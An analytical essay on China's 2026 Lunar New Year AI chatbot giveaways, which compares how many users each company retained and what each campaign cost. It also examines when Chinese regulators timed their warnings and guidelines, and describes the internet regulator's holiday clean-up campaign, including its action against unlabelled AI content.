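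A Chinese technology analyst quoted in Semafor's *China’s AI industry gears up for pivotal week* (2026) compared the contest to the Battle of Midway and thought the losers "might lose the entire future". Asia Society called the holiday "a rare chance to force scale adoption", since a company whose chatbot becomes people's default can earn money from their purchases and learn from the data. It added that the campaigns would be "expensive traffic-buying" if people left once the subsidies ended.

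A research director at the consultancy Gavekal told the Wall Street Journal that the gains from the giveaways were unlikely to last, because users can easily switch between chatbots. John Choi, an analyst at Daiwa quoted by the data company MoonFox, thought that the companies hadn't yet become firmly established in people's minds and that retention would be the number to watch.

### What the companies counted

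The companies published large usage figures as soon as the holiday began. Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) collected many of them. More than 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features between 6 and 17 February, and they gave the command "Qwen help me" more than 5 billion times. Yuanbao's users entered 3.6 billion lucky draws and made a billion pictures and other items with AI. Doubao had 1.9 billion interactions on New Year's Eve, and its users made more than 50 million avatars and 100 million holiday greetings. Baidu said on 10 February that Wenxin's monthly users had quadrupled since its campaign began.

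Most of these figures count actions rather than people. If all of Yuanbao's 114 million monthly users took part in the draws, they entered an average of about 32 draws each. People also entered the draws to get money, so a high total is weak evidence that they wanted a chatbot.

Baidu's 2019 promotion drew eleven times as many interactions as Doubao's, but Baidu still lost most of its new users by March. This is the best reason to distrust interaction counts in particular as a sign that users stayed.

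Some of the growth rates are just as hard to interpret. Bookings of cinema tickets through Qwen rose 372-fold on 15 and 16 February, but few people can have booked tickets through a chatbot before. App store rankings changed too quickly to show whether users stayed. Qwen led Apple's chart of free apps in China on 6 February, the day its campaign started. By 17 February it was fourth, behind Doubao, Yuanbao and a medical app called Afu, whose owner, Ant Group, was also paying people to join.

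Orders are more informative, because someone has to pay for them and receive the goods. According to MoonFox, Alibaba said Qwen had helped people place nearly 200 million orders during the festival. That is about one and a half for each of the 130 million shoppers, although the two figures may not cover the same days. The typical shopper may therefore have used the voucher and bought little else.

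The companies also hoped to reach older people and those in smaller cities and towns, who have been slower to adopt new technology. Caixin reported that nearly half of the orders placed through Qwen came from county-level towns, and that 49 percent of the people in Yuanbao's giveaway lived in third-tier cities or smaller places. A large part of China's population lives in such places, so the companies would have to publish the same shares for an ordinary month to show that the holiday had widened their audience.

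### How many people came each day

Daily users are a better measure than draws or commands because each person counts once. On 7 February, the second day of Alibaba's campaign, Qwen had 73.5 million daily users, according to QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that tracks app use, and Doubao had 78.7 million. Doubao then passed 144 million with its Gala promotion, according to Michigan Public. That works out at about 13 interactions per person on New Year's Eve and one gift for about every 1,400 people.

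Qwen's daily users had begun to fall before the end of February. Nomura's *2026年2月应用月度追踪* (2026), a broker's monthly review of QuestMobile data, put them at 5.7 million in January and 38 million in February. If those are monthly averages, and Qwen stayed near its January level until the campaign began, it must have averaged about 45 million daily users from 6 February onwards. That is far above the January level but well below the total for 7 February.

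AICPB, which tracks AI products, published much lower figures. Pan and Goh reported for Reuters that, according to its survey, Qwen had fewer than 10 million daily users in early February and 22 million on February 21. Yuanbao rose from 20 million in early February to 50 million on Lunar New Year's Eve, then fell more sharply than its two rivals. Qwen fell the least.

AICPB's findings conflict with QuestMobile's. If Qwen had dropped from 73.5 million daily users to 22 million, it would have lost more users than Yuanbao had at its peak, and its fall could not have been the smallest. AICPB must have recorded a much lower peak for Qwen. Outsiders can't tell which firm's figures were more accurate, and Alibaba had not published its own daily total when Michigan Public reported on the campaigns in March.

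Analysts nevertheless reached similar verdicts soon after the holiday. Morgan Stanley, also using QuestMobile data, judged that only Doubao and Qwen could keep their new users, according to Longport's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?*. But the bank made this assessment before Qwen's promotion had ended. Longport's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* noted that Qwen's coupons were valid until 3 March, so some of the people who seemed to be staying may still have been using coupons funded by Alibaba.

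### Who was still there in the summer

The longest series comes from Xsignal, a data firm that compiles a monthly ranking with the newspaper Beijing News. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) covers the first half of the year, and *AI应用月报* (杜, 罗 and 任, 2026) continues the series to August. The table gives monthly users in millions. "About" marks a figure calculated from a percentage or a rounded comparison in those reports or in the July edition.

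| App | January | February | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 330 | no figure | 528 | 553 |
| Qwen | 72 | 322 | over 200 | 175 |
| Yuanbao | no figure | about 130 | 79 | 68 |
| DeepSeek | about 140 | no figure | 165 | about 140 |

Qwen gained 250 million monthly users in February and still had 103 million of that gain, about two-fifths, in August. Most of the loss came when the campaign ended and its total fell to between 170 and 190 million. The total recovered to more than 200 million in June, then fell again. 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*, reported a fall of 14.55 percent in July.

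Yuanbao lost users more gradually than Qwen. It was down nearly 40 percent from its February peak by June and almost 50 percent in August. By then both apps had lost about the same share of their peak users, but Qwen had roughly levelled off, while Yuanbao was still losing 7 or 8 percent of its users a month.

Like Baidu's figures from 2019, these totals aren't true retention rates. Qwen was also growing quickly before the holiday. Alibaba had relaunched it only in November 2025, and Asia Society reported that it had more than 100 million monthly users before the campaign had properly started. It would probably have gained many more by August without the giveaways.

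DeepSeek is a rough comparison, since it does not appear among the companies that ran giveaways. It had about as many users in August as in January, even though it released V4 in between. Chatbot use in general was therefore not growing fast enough to double Qwen's users by itself. But DeepSeek had no new shopping service and no e-commerce group promoting it, so it can't show how Qwen would have done without the 3 billion yuan.

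Doubao is the hardest case to judge. It had roughly 60 percent more users in June than in January, stayed at around 500 million from March onwards and reached a new high in August. It kept growing for six months after the Gala, so something else probably attracted users too. Douyin, for example, brings people to Doubao all year. The Gala may have added users in February, but the monthly figures can't separate them from growth already under way.

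QuestMobile's figures, which cover only apps, show the same general pattern. According to TechNode (2026), Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. 观点网's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026) reported that by September Doubao had risen to 419 million, while Qwen had slipped to 158 million and DeepSeek to 123 million. The two firms' figures for Doubao differ by more than 100 million, partly because Xsignal also counts users of Doubao's website, but their figures for Qwen are fairly close.

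### How often they came back

Monthly user counts include people who open an app only once a month, so the count can stay high even when people rarely use the app. QuestMobile's autumn report suggests that something like this happened to Qwen. *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gave the average number of uses per person in September as 72 for Doubao, 65.9 for DeepSeek, 38.7 for Yuanbao and fewer than 20 for both Qwen and Wenxin.

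Multiplying those averages by the number of users gives a better idea of how much people use each app. In September, Doubao's 419 million users opened it about 30 billion times, and Qwen's 158 million opened it at most 3.2 billion times. Qwen had more than a third as many users as Doubao but was opened at most about a tenth as often.

Yuanbao does better on this measure. Multiplying Xsignal's August figure of 68 million users by QuestMobile's 38.7 uses per user gives about 2.6 billion uses a month. The two figures come from different firms and different months, so combining them may be misleading. Still, they suggest that Yuanbao, which commentators generally counted among the losers, may get almost as much use as Qwen. Tencent seems to have kept fewer but more committed users.

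Alibaba could reasonably reply that it wanted people to shop through Qwen, not chat with it. Somebody who asks Qwen for lunch twice a week might be worth more to a shopping company than somebody who chats with Doubao every evening and never pays. The Information observed at the time that China's big technology companies had not worked out how to get people to pay for AI. The 200 million orders at New Year don't show whether people got into the habit of shopping this way over the holiday, because Alibaba was paying for many of them. Alibaba could settle the question by publishing Qwen's orders for an ordinary month.

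### The price of a user who stayed

Alibaba's announced 3 billion yuan comes to about 29 yuan for each of the 103 million extra monthly users it had in August, little more than one voucher. The real cost per user was probably higher. If half of them would have joined anyway, Alibaba paid 58 yuan for each of the rest. The announced sum also leaves out advertising, though Alibaba presumably got some of the money back through sales on its own shopping sites.

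Baidu's 2019 campaign cost about 190 yuan for each extra daily user, but apps have far fewer daily users than monthly ones. In February, Qwen's daily users on QuestMobile's count were about 12 percent of its monthly users on Xsignal's. If the same was true of the people who stayed, Alibaba gained about 12 million daily users at roughly 250 yuan each, no better than Baidu. That cost is probably an overestimate, because February's monthly total included many people who came once for a voucher, and those who remained in August should have been more regular users. The true cost could well be below Baidu's, but it is unlikely to be near 29 yuan.

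The effects of the other three campaigns are harder to estimate. Yuanbao had nearly 33 million monthly users in September 2025, according to Caixin, which would put its gain by the following August at about 35 million and the cost again at about 29 yuan per added user. But Yuanbao may have grown considerably before the campaign began, so the giveaway probably won fewer users than that, at a higher cost per user. Baidu said that Wenxin's users had quadrupled but didn't give the starting number.

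ByteDance published no total for Doubao's campaign. Morgan Stanley estimated that the companies together spent more than 8 billion yuan, including advertising and the Gala. Subtracting the 4.5 billion that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu announced leaves about 3.5 billion. Even if ByteDance had spent all of that, the cost would be only 16 yuan for each of the 220 million or so monthly users Doubao had added by August. But Doubao was growing before the campaign and has grown since, so it is very doubtful that the campaign brought in most of those users.

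The Kimi app's monthly users rose from about 26 million to 42 million when Moonshot released its K3 model in mid-July. Moonshot attracted these users without a holiday or a reported giveaway. The total fell to about 35 million in August, so Kimi kept more than half of the gain for at least a month. The rise was much smaller than Qwen's 250 million, but people came because they wanted to try the model. So many came that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped selling new subscriptions on 19 July.

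A company that sells a better model doesn't seem to need the holiday. The holiday is more useful to a company that wants ordinary people to try something they haven't thought of doing, such as ordering noodles from a chatbot. Even then, judging by the evidence from 2026, most of them will do it only once or twice.

### The robots on stage

The four robot makers at the Gala were promoting a different kind of product. Semafor wrote in *China’s consumer AI ambitions on display* (2026) that the robots "stole the show". A few viewers could also win similar robots as prizes from Doubao.

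Very few families will buy a humanoid robot after seeing one dance on television, but the Gala also attracts investors, business customers and local officials, any of whom could be worth more to a robot maker than a million viewers. A rehearsed routine makes the company famous overnight, though it doesn't show that the robot can do useful work.

Semafor linked the robots and the giveaways to the government's hope that AI will revive weak consumer spending. That would give the state broadcaster a reason to put robots on stage that is separate from the makers' interest in sales.

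### Plans for February 2027

By early December 2026, no company appeared to have announced a giveaway for the next Lunar New Year or an AI partnership with the Gala. 每日经济新闻 reported that the state broadcaster had named Yu Lei as the show's director on 25 October. It will be her fifth Gala in a row as director.

A separate "AI Spring Festival gala" for 2027 began accepting entries in November, according to 中财网's *AI春晚启动叠加小豆APP上线 传媒板块迎双催化* (2026). The organisers want AI-made animated dramas, comic sketches, opera and pictures of hometown New Year customs. AI would be used to make this show, whereas AI firms sponsored the main Gala, but it is unlikely to draw nearly as large an audience.

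Future giveaways may be smaller. 杜 and 罗 suggested in their half-year review that the 2026 contest might have been the last of its kind, because companies now care more about paying customers and regular use than about downloads. QuestMobile's autumn report described the competition to become the main way people use AI as nearly over. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba spent the summer competing over AI tools for office work, which are harder to promote during a family holiday. Tencent's WorkBuddy reached 32 million monthly users in September, by QuestMobile's count.

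On the other hand, the companies keep launching consumer apps that nobody uses yet. In November ByteDance released Xiaodou, a personal assistant that gathers information from a user's other apps, and 中财网 described it as a rival to Tencent's Xiaowei. Like Qwen a year earlier, a new assistant such as this has a large company behind it, but people have yet to make a habit of using it. The market regulator's warning in February may make the company more careful about how it spends money to attract users.

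A lack of announcements in early December is not much evidence for or against new campaigns in 2027. Baidu and Tencent announced their 2026 campaigns only 23 days before Lunar New Year, and the same notice would put the first announcements for 2027 on about 14 January.

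## Why the market regulator warned companies two days before the holiday

On Friday 13 February 2026, two days before the holiday began, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) called in seven internet companies and warned them about their promotions. Alibaba's giveaway had been running for a week, and ByteDance's would start three days later. SAMR was probably reacting to what the companies were doing that month. It also released antitrust guidelines for internet platforms just before the break, but officials seem to have wanted to finish those before they left. Neither act is strong evidence for ChinaTalk's claim that regulators wait for attention to peak.

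### Two meetings and a set of guidelines

The seven were Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, JD.com, Meituan, Douyin and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's rapid-delivery service. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) reports that SAMR told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, and to keep their promotional campaigns in order. SAMR also told them to stop what officials call involution, meaning competition so costly that every competitor loses. The Communist Party's Politburo had targeted involution in July 2024, according to China Policy's *'lowest price across the web' may constitute abuse of dominance*.

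The Chinese term for such a meeting is *yuetan*, or summons. The regulator warns the companies, often naming them in public, but doesn't necessarily fine them. Cheng reports no fines from this meeting, and no order to end any particular promotion.

SAMR almost certainly had the AI giveaways in mind, though not only them, when it warned the companies. Cheng's report mentions neither AI nor red envelopes. The law firm CMS, in its *China regulatory update* (2026), discussed the meeting under a heading about AI red envelopes but wrote only that it "may have been related" to them. The list of attendees is better evidence. All four companies that ran the big AI giveaways were there, including Baidu, which had no part in the other obvious dispute, a price war over food delivery that JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale were fighting. Alibaba's Qwen vouchers belonged to both disputes, because people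 spent them on takeaway meals.

On the same Friday, SAMR joined the National Financial Regulatory Administration and the central bank in summoning six travel platforms, including Trip.com and Alibaba's mapping service Amap. Caixin's *China Regulators Summon Trip.com, Alibaba Units Over Lending Practices* (2026) reported that the problem was the consumer loans these companies arrange. The regulators told them to stop misleading advertising, disclose loan terms clearly and remind people to borrow sensibly, according to Wallstreetcn's *The Financial Regulatory Administration, in conjunction with the State Administration* (2026). The summons did not concern AI. It may have been related to New Year, when many people pay for long journeys, although most of them had presumably bought their tickets home by 13 February.

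News of the lending meeting came out that day. SAMR published its statement about the seven platforms on Saturday 14 February, the last official working day before the break.

SAMR issued the antitrust guidelines at about the same time. Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026) gives the date as Friday, while Bao's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026), also in Caixin, gives Saturday. SAMR probably adopted them on Friday and most people heard about them the next day.

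The guidelines explain how platforms can avoid breaking China's existing Anti-Monopoly Law. They give eight examples of risky conduct, such as rival platforms using algorithms to coordinate their prices, or a dominant platform forcing merchants to sell exclusively through it. Another is a dominant platform blocking links without good reason, much as WeChat had blocked Alipay's and Baidu's red envelopes. The last chapter states that the guidelines are not mandatory.

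The guidelines don't mention AI giveaways and would have done little to restrain them. Under Article 11, dominant platforms should not sell below cost without justification, whether through excessive subsidies or by using one business to subsidise another. Alibaba's spending of 3 billion yuan on Qwen resembles such a subsidy, but the chatbot had less than a quarter of Doubao's monthly users in January and would have been hard to describe as dominant. SAMR could have argued that Alibaba was using its strength in online shopping to pay for Qwen's growth. Alibaba could have cited Article 16 in response, which accepts promotions and new product launches as justifications if they last a reasonable time. Article 16 also rules out the defence that competitors were doing the same thing, which all four companies might have wanted to use.

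### What each explanation predicts

Regulators seeking the largest possible audience would hold back announcements that could go out earlier and release them when people are off work. They would choose New Year's Eve over the Saturday before it. They would also save their most newsworthy actions, such as record fines, for the holiday season.

If regulators are instead responding to companies, their warnings should follow promotions and price wars at any time of year and go to the companies involved. ChinaTalk also gives this explanation later in the same round-up, writing that SAMR "didn't like" the subsidy campaigns and responded with a warning. A response has to come soon after whatever prompted it, so on this account the agency had little freedom to choose its audience.

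Officials may also be finishing pending work before their offices close, as drug regulators seem to do. In that case, actions that were already nearly complete should come out on the last working days, whether or not anyone is watching. Officials might also deliberately choose those days because few people are watching. This second explanation is the opposite of ChinaTalk's claim and has much more research behind it.

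### Announcing things when people are distracted

DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, compared how American share prices respond to company results announced on Fridays and on other weekdays. Their sample covers 143,583 announcements between January 1995 and June 2006, of which only 8,166 came on a Friday. They measured how surprising each result was by

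surprise = (actual earnings per share − analysts' median forecast) / share price

and then compared the shares of companies with the best surprises and the worst. If investors are paying attention, the two groups should move apart at once. Over the day of the announcement and the next, they moved apart 15 percent less for Friday results than for others. From the second day to the 75th, they moved apart 70 percent more. About 60 percent of the total response to Friday news came late, compared with 40 percent for news on other days. Trading volume was also 8 percent lower around Friday announcements. Investors seem to have overlooked the news before the weekend and caught up with it afterwards.

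Companies apparently take advantage of this. An earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Pollet (2005), in *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that results were 45 percent more likely to be worse than expected if they came out on a Friday. In the model in the later version, a manager who cares about today's share price announces on a distracting day when

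news ≤ −γσ²

where zero is news exactly as expected, γ is how much investors dislike risk and σ² is how widely such news varies. Slightly bad news isn't worth hiding, because investors who miss it are less certain what the share is worth and pay less for it. Only news that is bad enough makes up for this.

Companies that announce on Fridays are smaller on average, but DellaVigna and Pollet's results held when they took size into account. South Korea provides a further check, because its financial sector moved from a six-day week to a five-day one in 2002. *The five-day workweek system and investor inattention* (2017) reports that while people still worked on Saturdays, investors responded more strongly to Friday news at first and less strongly later. The pattern reversed once Saturday was a day off, apparently because investors pay less attention to news just before a free day.

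If the same is true in China, the quiet day was Saturday 14 February 2026, the last working day before nine days off, and SAMR published its statement that day. Friday the 13th was not particularly quiet, because people had to work the next day.

Governments may also exploit distraction. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack when the World is not Watching?*, studied whether Israel timed its military operations in Gaza and the West Bank to avoid American news coverage. They listed predictable political and sporting events in the United States between 2001 and 2011, such as elections and presidential inaugurations, and kept those that dominated the television news. Israeli forces carried out attacks on 53.2 percent of the days just before such events, compared with 38.7 percent of other days, according to a summary by Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military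 Doctrines*. News reports the day after an attack were more likely than same-day reports to show funerals and interview victims' relatives, which may explain the timing.

A difference in frequency alone could have many causes, but Durante and Zhuravskaya also separated the operations that could wait from those that couldn't. Targeted killings, which the Israeli military treats as extremely urgent, showed no connection with the American news. The connection held only for operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and so bring bad publicity. Palestinian attacks showed no sign of such timing. This pattern is much stronger evidence of intention than a cluster of dates, because the timing changed only where someone had both a reason to choose the day and the freedom to choose it.

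### Whether Chinese regulators behave this way

SAMR had less reason to avoid attention than a company with bad results or an army that may kill civilians. Telling rich companies to compete fairly is presumably popular, though perhaps not with people who were using the companies' vouchers. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, Djourelova and Durante (2021) examined four decades of American executive orders. They found that presidents were more likely to sign orders just before days when other stories dominated the news, but only under divided government, when Congress was more likely to criticise them. This suggests that presidents avoid attention only when they expect criticism. SAMR faces no opposition party in the legislature, though other ministries can make trouble for a Chinese regulator.

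In 2011, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which then enforced part of China's antitrust law, announced on state television that it was investigating China Telecom and China Unicom, according to Zhang's *Strategic Public Shaming* (2018). Both companies were state-owned, and other parts of the government had resisted the investigation. Officials told Zhang that the NDRC hoped public opinion would put pressure on its opponents.

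Zhang collected ten NDRC investigations from 2011 to 2015, involving 95 companies. In three of them, the NDRC itself went to the state media. Zhang concluded that it did this to companies that refused to cooperate. Shares in one of them, the infant-formula maker Biostime, fell 22 percentage points more over three days than market movements would explain, a loss worth 27 times its eventual fine. In most cases, however, the NDRC kept quiet. It waited more than nine months to announce a fine on a group of insurers, and a decision against the liquor company Maotai disappeared overnight from a provincial website.

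Chinese regulators do choose how much attention a case gets, which makes ChinaTalk's general idea more plausible. SAMR took over the NDRC's antitrust work in 2018, but it also inherited the work of the State Administration for Industry and Commerce, and Zhang never saw that agency use publicity this way. The NDRC attracted attention by choosing a television channel and a stubborn target, on an ordinary Wednesday in November, and holidays play no role in Zhang's account.

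SAMR's February 2026 statement came at a poor time to hurt the companies through their share prices. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, JD.com and Meituan all trade in Hong Kong, where the exchange was closed when the statement came out on Saturday and had only one short session left before the holiday.

### Warnings at other times of year

Regulators summoned internet companies several other times in 2025 and 2026. The list below is incomplete, but it includes the main meetings about competition and promotions.

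| Date | Regulator | Companies | What was going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SAMR | JD.com, Meituan, Ele.me | Food-delivery price war |
| July 2025 | SAMR | The same three | Food-delivery price war |
| Disclosed 9 February 2026 | Transport-led group of ministries | Amap | New Year travel rush |
| 13 February 2026 | SAMR | Seven platforms | AI giveaways and food delivery |
| 13 February 2026 | Financial regulators and SAMR | Six travel platforms | New Year travel |
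| 23 March 2026 | Beijing city authorities | Twelve platforms | City campaign against involution |
| 11 June 2026 | Beijing city market regulator | Six shopping platforms | "618" shopping festival |

Three of the seven meetings became public in the week before the holiday, too many to be a coincidence, but they involved different groups of regulators with different complaints. Xinhua's *Chinese regulator summons Amap's ride-hailing service over management issues* (2026) reported that transport officials objected to how the service held down fares and handled emergencies. MLex's *China's ride-hailing platform AutoNavi called in over pricing, partner management* (2026), which uses another of Amap's names, connected that meeting with the travel rush. ORCA's *News in China* (2026) reported that local regulators in Zhejiang and Guangdong acted against misleading advertisements for holiday shopping.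 Much of this work is seasonal, and it takes place when the public is already paying attention.

The meetings of May and July 2025 are much better explained as responses to companies' conduct than as attempts to reach a holiday audience. Food-delivery companies were undercutting one another, so SAMR called them in, and when they continued, it called them in again. Bao describes the February meeting as the third such intervention in a year and the most sweeping. The first meeting came nine months before the AI giveaways, and no comparable holiday explains the timing of the first two.

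The March meeting came four weeks after the New Year break. Caixin's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026) reported that the authorities wanted to discuss problems they had found during a recent crackdown, including false advertising and interference in merchants' business. It was at least Amap's third summons in under two months. The city's market regulator and its commerce and tourism bureaus organised the meeting, rather than SAMR, so it shows only that Chinese regulators in general don't save such warnings for New Year.

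The "618" festival, named after 18 June, is one of China's largest online sales. The city regulator called in Taobao, Tmall, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu a week before the main day, while the promotions were running. It complained, for example, that Xiaohongshu hadn't told users their chances of winning a lucky draw, according to Caixin's *Beijing Summons E-Commerce Giants Over Excessive Competition* (2026). This is the closest parallel to February, because in both cases officials warned many of the same companies during a big promotion. A shopping festival also draws a large audience, so the regulator may have wanted publicity. But its complaints were specific enough to be useful to the companies.

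Large penalties should be the best test of ChinaTalk's claim, because a regulator would most want people to notice them. SAMR imposed its largest penalty in the CMS list on 17 April 2026, two months after New Year, when it fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan for failing to check food sellers' licences. The investigation may not have been ready in February, but that would mean the date depended on its progress, not on the holiday.

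One smaller penalty fits ChinaTalk's explanation better. SAMR fined Kuaishou's shopping service about 26.7 million yuan in December 2025 and gave details of the case on 30 January, inside the four-week pre-holiday window. SAMR had already finished the case, so it could have explained it earlier. But most people were still at work on 30 January, 18 days before New Year, and the delay of several weeks was shorter than the one in the insurance case that Zhang describes.

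The need to act before some holiday promotions ended would explain the date of the February warning, even if officials didn't care how many people read about it. Baidu and Tencent had announced their giveaways 19 days earlier, and Alibaba's had been running for a week. If SAMR had waited until offices reopened on 24 February, Tencent's giveaway and ByteDance's New Year's Eve promotion would have been over.

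### Three months from draft to guidelines

The guidelines are a better test of the other two explanations because officials could have issued them later. No company was about to do anything that depended on a voluntary document about antitrust law, so the timing should reflect any preference officials had about the audience.

SAMR released its draft antitrust guidelines for internet firms on 15 November 2025 (Xinhua, *Internet platforms*, 2025). The draft already covered eight kinds of risk (Cheng, *SAMR unveils draft antitrust guideline for internet firms*, 2025). Baidu and Tencent announced their giveaways more than two months later, so the guidelines can't have begun as a response to them. Public consultation closed on 29 November. The text was revised on 28 January 2026 and adopted on 13 February (Digital Policy Alert, *State Administration for Market Regulation drafted guidelines on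 anti-monopoly compliance*, 2026).

*China clarifies antitrust expectations for tech platforms in new guidelines* (Li, 2026) reported that SAMR's final version covers a broader range of platforms than the draft and extends obligations to the merchants who sell on them. SAMR may have strengthened the passage on subsidies after seeing the first AI campaigns, but the revised text is dated nine days before Alibaba started handing out its vouchers.

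The 16 days between the revised text and its adoption left room to choose a date. It seems more likely that the guidelines needed a few more signatures and nobody wanted to leave them until 24 February than that officials timed the release to attract or avoid attention. An official seeking attention might have waited until everyone was on holiday, but SAMR released the guidelines before the holiday started. The last working day was about the best date for avoiding attention, but officials had little to gain from hiding non-binding advice whose draft had been public for three months.

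SAMR had done almost the same thing five years earlier. It published China's first antitrust guidelines for internet platforms on 7 February 2021, after a consultation the previous November, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. That was a Sunday, five days before Lunar New Year, but an official working day to make up for time off during the holiday. The weekend release still received international coverage. Reuters' *China issues new anti-monopoly rules targeting its tech giants* (2021) described it as tightening restrictions on technology companies.

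| | 2021 guidelines | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Draft released | 10 November 2020 | 15 November 2025 |
| Final version | 7 February 2021 | 13 February 2026 |
| Days from draft to final version | 89 | 90 |
| Days before Lunar New Year's Day | 5 | 4 |

Both sets of guidelines came out less than a week before New Year, and drafting took almost exactly the same time in each case. If SAMR needs about three months to turn a draft into final guidelines, any draft it releases in mid-November will be ready in mid-February, which was just before the holiday in 2021 and 2026. Alternatively, officials may have treated New Year as the deadline and worked back from it. ChinaTalk could cite the timing as evidence that regulators have "learned to time their moves". A year when the holiday fell in January would help to separate these explanations, because the guidelines would be expected earlier only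 if officials were working to a holiday deadline.

SAMR may time the start of each process more deliberately than the end. It published the earlier draft the day before Singles' Day, China's biggest online shopping event, and the later one four days after it. Shoppers and merchants are thinking about how e-commerce platforms behave that week. If SAMR does like to publish when people are interested, its November publications are at least as likely to show this as its February ones.

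SAMR's binding rules do not appear to be timed to New Year either. On 18 December 2025, it and the internet regulator issued measures on platforms' rules for merchants and customers. These took effect on 1 February, inside the pre-holiday window, but officials had set that date in December, and rules often start on the first of a month. Separate rules on how platforms set prices took effect on 10 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation rules on internet platform pricing behaviour*. If SAMR had wanted to impress a holiday audience, it would have done better to release one of these sets of rules in the last week before the holiday than a document with no binding force of its own.

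### What the companies did after the warning

The warning had no visible effect on the holiday campaigns of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which all continued. Caixin wrote on 18 February that the companies had spent the holiday "showering users with billions of yuan in subsidies". Semafor described the giveaways on New Year's Eve as aggressive, the same complaint SAMR had made.

The companies may have changed things that outsiders couldn't see, such as the small print of a lucky draw. SAMR hadn't publicly told them to stop, and by 13 February they had already bought the advertising and promised the prizes. Cancelling the red envelopes two days before the holiday would also have annoyed many people. If SAMR wanted to prevent the giveaways, it needed to act in January, when the companies announced them. A warning in mid-February was more likely to influence the next campaign.

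## Why the internet regulator runs a campaign every Lunar New Year

The day before SAMR met the seven platforms, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published two notices about online content. In one it reported penalties for unlabeled AI-generated material, and in the other it opened a month-long clean-up of the internet for the holiday. The CAC has clearly timed this clean-up to Lunar New Year since at least 2022. But its reason seems to differ from the one ChinaTalk gave. It worries about what hundreds of millions of people will read over the holiday, whether or not they notice the CAC.

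### Two notices on one Thursday

The CAC penalised 13,421 accounts and had more than 543,000 items removed in its campaign against unlabelled AI content, TechNode reported. Some account holders had used AI to invent stories and incidents, and others had impersonated public figures. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) lists Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat among the platforms.

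Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated material published online in China has had to carry a visible or audible label and hidden metadata that helps the authorities trace its source. A mandatory national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), sets out how to apply both.

Li called the penalties the first major enforcement action the CAC had disclosed since labelling became compulsory five and a half months earlier. The CAC had already punished people for misusing AI in other ways. Jiang (2025) reported in *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* that the CAC announced action against more than 11,000 accounts for impersonation in November 2025. A week before that announcement, AI copies of the actress Wen Zhengrong had caused a scandal by appearing in three livestreams at once, in different clothes and selling different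 products. Those cases involved impersonation and false advertising rather than missing labels, so they don't contradict Li's description. They also show the CAC responding to a scandal in a month without a public holiday.

The holiday campaign, "Clear and Bright: 2026 Creating a Joyful and Harmonious Spring Festival Online Environment", was much broader. Chinascope's *Beijing Launches Campaign to Boost Birth Rates by Censoring Anti-Marriage Content Online* (2026) lists four areas of concern. The first was content that stirs up bad feeling, such as posts that discourage marriage and childbearing, feuds between celebrity fan clubs, and displays of wealth disguised as holiday shopping. The CAC also wanted platforms to remove badly made AI content, false rumours, and illegal or suspect services such as gambling promotions and paid fortune-telling.

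The AI content that worried the CAC included text with muddled logic or no information, and classic cartoons altered to add violence. The regulator also singled out mass-produced stories about family quarrels, which presumably appeal to people who have just spent the holiday with relatives. The examples in AFP's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content* (2026) are parental favouritism, fights between siblings, and conflict between wives and their mothers-in-law.

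### A date that moves with the holiday

The CAC has run Clear and Bright campaigns since 2021, when it held 15, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Enforcement Trends From China’s Cyberspace Regulator in 2022*. The Chinese website ganhuoku.cn (2025) describes the holiday clean-up as the regular first task of each year. The table lists the last five holiday clean-ups. "AI named" means that press reports or policy summaries mention AI among the targets.

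| Lunar New Year's Day | Campaign announced | Days before | Main targets | AI named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2022 | 25 January | 7 | Online abuse, celebrity fan groups, worship of money | No |
| 22 January 2023 | 18 January | 4 | Covid rumours, gambling and fraud, superstition, wasted food | No |
| 10 February 2024 | 29 January | 12 | Hostility, false information, pornography, showing off wealth | No |
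| 29 January 2025 | 19 January | 10 | Extreme opposition, false information, vulgarity, unfair pricing | Yes |
| 17 February 2026 | 12 February | 5 | Negative emotions, low-quality AI content, rumours, gambling | Yes |

In each of these five years, the CAC announced its campaign between four and 12 days before Lunar New Year's Day, even though the date of the holiday varied by almost four weeks. The regulator can't have been following a fixed date in the Western calendar, because 12 February, when it announced the 2026 campaign, was three weeks after the holiday in 2023.

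The CAC starts a month of work just before the holiday and asks platforms to add staff while other workers are leaving, so a rush to finish work before the break doesn't explain the campaign either.

AI first appears in the holiday campaign on 19 January 2025, when the CAC named the use of AI tools to create false images or misleading topics about the holiday, according to China Daily's *Monthlong online safety campaign kicks off* (2025). That was a day before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek's success can't have prompted it. The CAC may have had AI in mind earlier, since its plan for 2024 included the labelling of AI content, although Digital Policy Alert's summary of that year's holiday campaign, *Announced Qinglang 2024 Spring Festival Internet Environment Improvement Special Action* (2024), doesn't mention AI. By 2026, low-quality AI content had become one of the campaign's four main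 areas.

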